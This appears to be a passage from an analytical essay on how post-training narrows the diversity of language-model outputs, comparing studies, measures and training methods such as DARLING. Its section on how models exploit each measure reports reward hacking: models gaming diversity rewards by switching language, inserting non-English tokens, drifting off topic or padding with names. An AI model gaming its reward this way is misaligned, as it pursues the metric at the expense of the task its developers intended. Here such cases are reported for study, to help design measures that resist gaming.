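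Instruct's 38% loss doesn't isolate the effect of its broader examples. Its developers began from the fine-tuned Think model, which had already lost 62% of its variety, and further fine-tuning on the broader examples restored some of it. This left more variety for preference optimization to remove than on the Think path. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five training sequences because a single sequence can't separate a stage's own effect from the effects of earlier stages. Olmo's paths differ in their data and starting points as well as their stages, so comparing them shows that the examples may matter, but not how much.

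RL-Zero kept its variety, but its versions answered only 50–61% of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 93% for Think. Its developers used no KL penalty, so the idealized model predicts that it should eventually settle on one answer. But in the example with A and B, a model that is right half the time has lost little variety, so RL-Zero's training may have stopped before the collapse. Variety also depended on the type of reward. Versions rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, while those rewarded for code that passed its tests kept 88%.

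On several open-ended tasks, wording became more varied while meaning became less varied. For stories, Think's score for varied word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who measured only wording would have concluded that post-training made the stories more varied. The size of the contrast is uncertain because the researchers ran every model at a temperature of 0.6. The developers recommend 1.0 for the base model, which can repeat itself at low temperatures.

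Turning off Think's step-by-step reasoning made its answers less accurate but did not restore the lost variety. In Parikh's census, turning reasoning off made most models' answers less conventional. Both results can hold because Parikh measured how much one-word answers differed from those of other models, while Karouzos and colleagues measured how much one model's longer answers differed from each other. The models Parikh tested also had a setting for turning reasoning off, whereas Karouzos and colleagues made Think answer without reasoning, which it had not been trained to do.

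### Lost errors and lost alternatives

Some of the variety lost in training consisted of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated this from the loss of useful variety by measuring diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, once among all answers and once among only the correct ones. If training removed only errors, the correct answers would stay as varied as before.

| Task | Share of the lost diversity that was also lost among correct answers |
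|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable requirements | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets of problems) | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

In instruction following, most of the lost variety came from a narrowing among acceptable answers. On HumanEval, nearly all of it came from the removal of errors when measured with a general text encoder. But Think's correct programs were fairly uniform in structure, so this measurement may underestimate the narrowing among correct solutions.

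This narrowing makes repeating a question less useful, because the model keeps solving it the same way. On a set of algebra problems, Think without its reasoning and a version of RL-Zero both got about 49% right, but RL-Zero's correct answers were twice as varied. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised RL-Zero's accuracy by 15 points and Think's by only 7.

Cultural homogenization is mostly a concern in tasks where nobody can check the answers. On a set of prompts about contested values, Think's responses were 78% less diverse than the base model's, measured by embedding distance. For stories, the Vendi Score fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, yet a judging model preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Some of the lost variety presumably came from bad stories. To find out how much came from good ones, researchers would have to compare variety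 among stories of equal quality, preferably with human judges.

### Where the winning answer comes from

*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (Samanta, Holtzman and West, 2026) tested two open models by asking for random choices, such as a digit or a die roll, with 100 different openings that ranged from playful to formal. The numbers the base models chose most often changed with the opening. After supervised fine-tuning, every opening led to nearly the same distribution, which closely resembled one the base model had already produced for some opening. Later training stages mostly shifted more probability onto the numbers that were already most likely.

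The resemblance is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers chose the best match among 100 candidates after seeing the result. The loss of sensitivity to wording doesn't depend on that choice, and it fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that rewording a request changes finished assistants' answers little.

Fortier, Chen and West argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) that models already converge in pretraining and that fine-tuning reveals this convergence. When they gave the Llama 3.1 8B base model the opening words of a metaphor about time, its images ranged from rubber bands to worms. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before those words, 87% of its completions used a river. With the same addition, the base versions of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 used a thief in 85% and 76% of completions. This happened without post-training, but recent base models may have learned the habits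 of assistants from chatbot text on the web.

Fortier and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama base model on about a thousand examples, planting one metaphor for each of five topics. When the planted metaphor used the image that the model already favoured, that image appeared in 48–92% of the fine-tuned model's metaphors on the topic. The model did not adopt planted metaphors that used food. For example, after fine-tuning on the metaphor that time is a sandwich, it still most often wrote that time is a river.

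They conclude from this that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but can't introduce it. That conclusion is too strong, because five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor were enough to teach a model the metaphor. Seven copies are less than 1% of the examples, and a developer who takes all the example answers from two older models could easily repeat a pattern that often.

Parikh's favourite word is another possible exception. The OLMo 3.1 32B base model never produced "serendipity" in 199 attempts at picking a word. After supervised fine-tuning, it was the most common answer, at 14%. Preference optimization then reduced its share to 7%, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 2%. The word occurs in 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. In some of these, a simulated tool returns random words, and "serendipity" is the most frequent. Only retraining without those examples could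 show whether they caused the increase.

Pretraining therefore seems to determine many of the favourites, while the fine-tuning examples affect how strongly they dominate and sometimes add new ones.

### Why earlier studies blamed preference training

In 2023, Kirk and colleagues found that models give less varied answers after reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns to predict people's ratings, than after supervised fine-tuning alone. Their comparison measures only the variety lost in the later stage, so supervised fine-tuning could have removed more. Padmakumar and He compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT, which had been through both stages, so their comparison can't show which stage reduced variety either.

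Later stages of training remove variety in many models. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measures diversity by how much more predictable each further answer becomes when a model is given the earlier ones. By this measure, which needs no embeddings, the diversity of OLMo 2 7B's answers fell at each of the three stages, even among answers of similar length.

Mingyi Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, found that all ten of Qwen3-14B's answers had the same meaning for 28.5% of factual questions, compared with 1% for its base model. According to Parikh, Liu traces the loss to preference optimization. But the measure counts only questions on which all ten answers agree, so if fine-tuning cut ten different answers to two and preference optimization cut two to one, the whole loss would appear to come from preference optimization. The rate also varied among models. It was 5.5% for a small Llama model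 and 0.5% for Tülu 3, whose one-word answers also remained the least conventional in Parikh's test.

### What open models can tell us about closed ones

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their base models or the versions saved after each training stage, so outsiders can't repeat these measurements on the assistants that most people use. Measurements on open models show that supervised fine-tuning can cause the largest loss of variety, and that base models can already favour the answers that later dominate. They can't show how much each stage contributes to the lack of variety in Claude or GPT-6.

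The leading assistants are likely to differ from the models whose training has been fully traced. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) finds that the effect of each stage depends on the training recipe and the size of the model, and notes that developers now often alternate between methods instead of completing them one by one. When they do, the loss of variety may not come from a single stage. The fully traced models are also much smaller than the leading assistants and probably received much less reinforcement learning.

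How a company runs a model also affects its answers. Parikh tested the finished version of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, an open model, both on a local computer with reduced numerical precision and through a commercial service. Its surprisal was 3.57 bits locally and 1.90 bits through the service, and its most common answer was the same in only 58 of the 96 categories. This gap is as large as many of the differences between training stages.

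DeepSeek V3-0324 and V3.2 share a base model, but their answers show how much later training can change variety. V3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in only 7. At temperature 0, the gap in surprisal between them shrank from 1.62 bits to 0.55, so V3.2 differs mainly in how widely it spreads its answers. V3.2 had both continued training and a new reinforcement learning recipe, and nobody outside the company can tell which change made the difference. Training on text from other models can't fully explain uniformity, since both versions had some in their training history.

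Outsiders can train some closed models further. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) ran preference optimization on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini through the company's service. But this starts from a finished assistant, which may already have lost most of its variety. A developer could check for that earlier loss by running Parikh's 96 prompts on its internal copies and publishing how often each answer occurred. Those results would reveal little about its training methods.

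## Which diversity measures should guide training

A developer who wants a less repetitive assistant first has to decide where repetition is a fault, because rewarding variety everywhere would improve the assistant's poems but introduce errors into its arithmetic. If a thousand people ask for 17 × 24, all of them should get 408, but if they ask for a poem about the sea, they should get many different poems. If they ask whether their country should admit more migrants, several answers are defensible and many others rest on false claims.

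### Which differences matter

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests into eight categories and states for each one what should vary between two answers.

| Task | Example | What should vary |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer | the largest Spanish-speaking country | nothing |
| Several right answers | any Spanish-speaking country | the answer |
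| Random choice | a roll of a die | the outcome |
| Problem with a checkable solution | the number of divisors of 196 | the method, not the result |
| Open-ended problem or design | a comfortable room that uses little energy | the approach |
| Encyclopedia question | why Isaac Newton is famous | the factual perspective |
| Creative writing | a riddle | plot, tone, genre and so on |
| Advice or opinion | a good Mother's Day gift | the point of view |

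One test of diversity is whether a user would find two answers meaningfully different. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) makes this test more precise by counting two answers as different if someone who has read one would probably benefit from reading the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as one.

To test whether the categories match ordinary judgment, Jain and colleagues showed 22 people 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers. They asked half the people only whether the answers differed in a meaningful way, and told the other half what kind of difference to look for. The two groups' majority verdicts largely agreed (correlation 0.90). Verdicts from language models told what to look for matched those of the group without this guidance about equally well (0.90 to 0.94), compared with about 0.8 for embedding distance and 0.65 for differences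 in vocabulary.

Much of the models' lead comes from tasks such as die rolls, where a difference is easy to recognize. In creative writing, where people agreed with one another least often, embedding distance (0.79) did better than two of the three models (0.67 and 0.74). Each category has only 15 pairs, so none of these rankings is reliable.

The categories also don't settle who decides which differences matter. In January 2026, Rios-Sialer proposed that users, evaluators and the communities affected by a model should choose the features that matter to them and decide how to score them. Researchers would then measure how much the model's answers concentrate on a particular value of each feature. In the love story about a nurse, the features were the nurse's gender and the kind of couple. When the opening made the nurse a man, Claude wrote more same-sex couples, but it sometimes changed the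 story so that the nurse was a woman after all. A general similarity score would not reveal this pattern. But different groups will choose different features, and the developer still has to decide which ones to use.

Estève and colleagues argue, following the philosopher Sarkar, that the reason for wanting variety should determine the measure. Some reasons are practical, such as giving users less generic answers, and others are ethical, such as representing cultures and opinions fairly. A count of useful ideas may be enough for a company that wants its assistant to be better at brainstorming, but a measure of fair representation must also account for who holds the ideas.

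### The case for leaving variety to users

Developers could instead make the default answer as reliable as possible and let people ask for alternatives. Zhang and colleagues concede that they don't know how much variety users want. One person asked repeatedly for the best car to buy will name the same car, while a crowd will name many, and it isn't obvious which an assistant should resemble. Somebody who asks about a drug interaction or a legal deadline needs the same correct answer every time. Personalization might supply the remaining variety. In Thejaswi and colleagues' equations, it preserved more of the difference between writers than a shared model did.

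This argument is good when a question has one right answer, but weaker for open questions, because a person who has received a good story idea has little reason to ask for another. As in Doshi and Hauser's social dilemma, uniform stories harm readers as a group, so we can't expect individual writers to prevent this by changing their prompts. Personalization helps only if it changes the content of the answer as well as the tone, and the assistant has nothing to adapt to when a user is new or anonymous.

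### Reward, release check and monitor

Developers can use a diversity measure as a reward during training or as a check before release, and researchers can use one to monitor society over many years. Each use has different requirements.

A diversity measure used as a reward has to be quick to compute, because training computes it for every answer the model generates. It also has to be hard to game, because the model will learn to exploit any flaw. A diversity check before release can be slower and can include human readers, but it loses its value if the model was trained on the same measure. Such checks are rare. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 67 papers that introduced benchmarks and found that over 90% judged a model by a single answer or by its best one, so developers who compete on benchmarks gain little from variety.

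A measure used to monitor homogenization has to stay the same for years. It also has to cover what people write and believe, since varied answers from a model don't guarantee variety among the public. If it includes models' answers, it should weight each model by its number of users.

| Measure | Unit | Blind spot | Cost | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | word sequence | old ideas in new words | very low | warning of verbal repetition |
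| Embedding distance | whole text | length; opposite opinions on one topic | low | comparing versions at equal length |
| Vendi Score | whole text | the same, and noise counts as variety | low | comparing samples of equal size |
| Number of different answers, by a trained classifier | idea or answer | the classifier's errors | moderate | reward, combined with quality |
| Effective number of ideas, labelled by people or a strong model | idea | how finely the labeller divides ideas | high | release check for open requests |
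| Effective number of claims | factual claim | truth; length of answers | high | release check for informational requests |
| Effective number, average and variance of survey answers | opinion | reasons behind the opinions | very high | long-term monitor |

### How models exploit each measure

**Distinct n-grams** reward odd wording. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on competition mathematics. They gave more reward to correct solutions whose four-word sequences did not appear in the model's other attempts. The model often learned to switch to another language or comment on how hard the problem was. It solved 22.5% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 23.4% after training for correctness alone.

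The share of distinct n-grams can also hide a loss of diversity. When Li and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B for quality alone, the average number of different answers in ten attempts fell from 5.28 to 2.08, but the share of distinct four-word sequences fell only from 93.9% to 92.8%. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the number of different answers fell from 2.95 to 2.31 while the share of distinct sequences rose from 91.7% to 94.6%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to diagnose a collapse when the entropy of answers, the share of unique n-grams and the spread of rewards all fall together. Developers following that rule would probably have missed the loss in the larger model, because its share of distinct sequences rose.

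**Embedding distance** rewards a model for drifting off topic. Given the median cosines Schaeffer and colleagues measured, a model rewarded for cosine distance would receive about 0.30 for a new idea and 0.89 for ignoring the question. It could also raise its score just by writing less if the encoder, like DeBERTa, rates short texts as less alike. With another encoder, it might raise its score by writing more.

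*Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) describes a program that rewrites training examples. The method computes distances only among the rewrites that pass a task check, and gives no diversity reward if fewer than two pass. This prevents a model from earning a higher reward by changing the subject, but it doesn't remove the incentive to manipulate length.

**Counts of ideas** depend on how well a classifier judges whether two answers express the same idea. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,000 pairs of answers that they had labelled themselves. On 100 further pairs, it agreed with their labels 79% of the time according to the main text and 71% according to the appendix. Such errors distort the count even when it isn't used for training. If a classifier missed one match in five at random, a model that repeated one idea ten times would appear to have about two ideas. A model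 trained to raise the count will learn to produce the repetitions that the classifier misses.

A stronger judge can also be fooled. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes models that began to insert non-English tokens into their stories when trained directly on their own verdicts. N-gram repetition, which the paper used as a check and not as a reward, rose from 11.5 to 13.6 with this direct training and fell to 7.5 with the paper's own method.

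A model can exploit even a count of names by crowding a story with them. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) rewards variety in genre, tone, style and named entities, such as people and places. One version also penalizes stories whose number of names is far from usual, to reduce the gain from doing this.

### Training for variety

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes only the pairs of answers that the model learns from. Ordinary preference optimization often teaches a model to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one. This method instead treats every answer near the top score as good enough, and teaches the model to prefer the most unusual of these to the most ordinary of the low-scoring answers.

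In one test, Llama 3.1 8B generated 10,000 characters, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The original model named more than a tenth of them Astrid. After ordinary preference optimization, the number of distinct values per attribute averaged 8.5% of the number of valid characters. With Lanchantin and colleagues' method, it averaged 54.1%, at about the same quality. They report this as "45.6% more diverse", but 45.6 is the difference in percentage points, and the second figure is more than six times the first.

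The other headline figure, a 74.6% increase in story diversity, is for lists of five story keywords, and the quality score fell by 6.4%. When the original Llama wrote full paragraphs from these keywords, the number of different words was only 15% higher than with ordinary preference optimization, and quality was 2% lower.

In one example, the measured gain in diversity depended heavily on the choice of index. For a story called "The Eyes of the World", ordinary training produced 31 different keywords in 16 lists, and the new method produced 58, with equal quality scores. The effective number of keywords at order 2 rose proportionally more, from 15.6 to 42, because "witness" and "global" no longer dominated. But the new lists contain "ominous", "enigmatic" and "mystical", which may all lead to the same kind of story.

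DARLING, Li and colleagues' main method, rewards both quality and difference in meaning. The model writes several answers to a request, and a classifier identifies which of them are equivalent. The reward for each answer is its quality multiplied by the share of the other answers that differ from it. Suppose two of four jokes about programming rely on the double meaning of "bug". Each differs from two of the other three, so a bug joke with a quality of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.6. A joke unlike the rest with a quality of 0.7 gets the full 0.7, so training reinforces it more.

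| Model | Training | Different answers in ten | Win rate on general requests | Creative-writing rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none added | 5.28 | 31.9% | 636 |
| | quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% | 659 |
| | DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 905 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | none added | 2.95 | 44.6% | 737 |
| | quality only | 2.31 | 73.3% | 1,261 |
| | DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% | 1,531 |

In this comparison, more variety did not lower quality. Li and colleagues suggest that a model that tries more kinds of answer during training also finds better ones. They also tested Lanchantin and colleagues' method on the smaller model, which then gave 4.34 different answers in ten and had a win rate of 43.5%.

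The first column of results is weaker evidence because Li and colleagues trained their classifier on the same human labels as the classifier used in the test. The model may have learned to produce outputs that score well under those labels. Mathematics provides a more independent check because a program verifies the answers. With 128 attempts at each problem, a small Qwen model solved 61% of the problems at least once after training with DARLING, compared with 53% after training for correctness alone.

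One of their examples also suggests that retraining may make the model give explanations the user doesn't want. A user asks for a single website that sells leather wallets and says that no reasoning is necessary. The original 70B model answers "Amazon" four times. The retrained model names Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, each time with a long explanation. Li and colleagues call the two Bellroy answers meaningfully distinct because they give different reasons, but the second answer wouldn't help a shopper who wanted another shop.

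DARLING uses the same notion of difference for every open-ended request. In preliminary experiments, Jain and colleagues replaced its classifier with models that took the task's category into account. This change increased variety further where it was useful, and the reward could suppress variety on tasks with one right answer.

Some newer methods teach a model to vary its answers on demand. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to respond differently depending on special mode tokens in the prompt. *PRISM* (2026) also aims for variety on demand, and reports that its approach kept a model's solutions varied during later reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Developers using such methods wouldn't have to set one level of variety for all users.

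*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues against using any diversity bonus, because such bonuses rely on rough metrics that can rank models wrongly. It treats variety as the rational response to not knowing which answer is best. If half of all readers want a comic poem and half want a sad one, writing one of each gives every reader something to like, whereas two comic poems please only half of them. When the right answer is certain, there is no reason for variety. The developer has to estimate the uncertainty correctly, because a reward model that greatly overestimates the probability that everyone prefers comic poems would still lead to only comic poems.

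### Can prompting suffice?

Jiang and colleagues concluded from the Artificial Hivemind study that solutions have to come from training, because answers stayed alike under min-p, a sampling method that its inventors promoted as increasing variety. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampling method is not evidence about other methods, and that Jiang and colleagues tested no training remedy. They add that the human ratings min-p's inventors collected show, on reanalysis, no advantage over ordinary sampling in variety or quality.

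*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* also concludes that changing how the model generates answers, without further training, can't solve the problem alone. But its main test of such a change was switching off step-by-step reasoning, rather than asking the model for varied answers.

There is good evidence that assistants can give more varied answers than they normally do. Zhang and colleagues sent each of 100 requests eight times to GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro. Neither paraphrasing the request nor adding a general instruction to be original helped much. When the researchers kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, all three models' answers became roughly as varied as those of eight human writers. Those writers were the researchers themselves, all from one institution, so a broader group's answers would probably have varied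 more.

*Verbalized Sampling* uses a similar idea in a single request. It attributes much of the loss of variety to raters who prefer familiar text, and counters this loss by asking the model for several answers with a probability for each. A user might ask for five jokes about coffee, and the software would then pick one at random, weighted by the stated probabilities.

Asking for probabilities may add little to a plain request for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the two prompts on simple questions with many possible answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities when simply asked for all of them, and 78% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92% and 89%. The comparison measures how complete one user's list is, not how varied the answers would be if a hundred users each received a single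 draw.

Asking for variety can also be counterproductive when a question has one right answer. On such questions, Jain and colleagues found that higher temperatures and general requests for different responses produced an average of two different answers in five attempts. When the prompt named the relevant kind of difference, the three commercial models gave only one answer. This method depends on the model recognizing the type of task, which commercial models did correctly about 85% of the time and open models about half the time.

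It is less clear how much prompting reduces quality. Jain and colleagues found a large trade-off between quality and variety for GPT-4o when they measured variety by vocabulary and quality by a general reward model's scores, but hardly any when they used measures suited to each task. The second comparison is more relevant to users, although it relies on language models to judge both quality and variety.

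Prompting can be enough for a person who wants alternatives, but it does much less for a population in which most people ask once and accept the answer. If eight people each ask a model for one story idea, they can all get similar ideas, even if the model would have offered something new on a second request. To vary first answers through prompting, the company would have to generate several answers to each request and give the user a random one, which multiplies the cost of every reply. Training costs more at the start but makes first answers more varied at no extra cost per reply. The case for training is good for open-ended requests, though the best evidence comes from models with at most 70 billion parameters, and nobody has published a comparable test on a leading assistant.

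### A combination of measures

I would start the release check with the effective number of ideas, measured as the Hill number of order 1. A developer could ask each new version the same open-ended questions fifty times each and have people or a strong model label the idea in each answer. The developer would then report the effective number along with the share of the most common idea, to show whether one idea dominates. For questions with one right answer, the effective number should be 1.

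The effective number should be compared with a human baseline, because no fixed value is right for every question. When Zhang and colleagues each named a winner of the Fields Medal, a prize in mathematics, the eight of them named seven different people. In five answers printed for comparison, GPT-4o named Maryam Mirzakhani four times and Terence Tao once. The baseline also guards against too much variety, since a model that produces many more ideas than people do may be producing nonsense. To keep chatbots' answers out of the baseline, researchers would need to supervise participants or use answers from before late 2022.

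Developers should filter answers for quality before counting how many are different. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Llama 3.2 1B gave 6.74 different answers in ten, while GPT-4o gave 2.88. The benchmark's utility score counts an answer's quality only if the idea is new, and it gives later answers less weight because many users will have stopped asking by then. GPT-4o scored higher on this measure, 3.27 to 2.81. A model that repeated one perfect answer ten times would score 2.24. I would also publish quality and variety separately, because a gain in one can hide a loss in the other when they are combined.

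These three elements can still fail to detect that a point of view has disappeared. Suppose a hundred people and two versions of a model suggest ways for a city to reduce traffic jams, and all the suggestions pass the quality filter.

| Remedy | People | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion charge | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| More buses | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Cycle lanes | 20% | 10% | 20% |
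| Wider roads | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Deliveries at night | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Effective number (order 1) | 3.9 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

Version A is less diverse than the people. Version B is exactly as diverse as they are, but it omits a remedy that a fifth of them prefer. The developer should therefore compare each remedy's share of the model's answers with its share among the people, and check which groups hold the missing views. If most supporters of wider roads live in the suburbs, suburban users will rarely see their position.

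Deciding which views are defensible, and whether they should appear equally often or in proportion to their support, requires value judgments. Rios-Sialer's proposal is most useful here, because it lets the people affected say which omissions matter before the developer sees the results. The developer should publish its choices so that others can dispute them.

The training reward should use a different measure from the release check. The best-supported candidate for the reward is quality multiplied by difference in meaning, as in DARLING. Jain and colleagues' categories can be used to turn off the diversity term where variety is unwanted. The release check should not use the judges or labelled examples from training, and people should read a sample of the answers counted as different to see whether the model has only learned to elaborate. Outside researchers should run the long-term monitor,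 since a developer can't observe people who use rival assistants or none at all.
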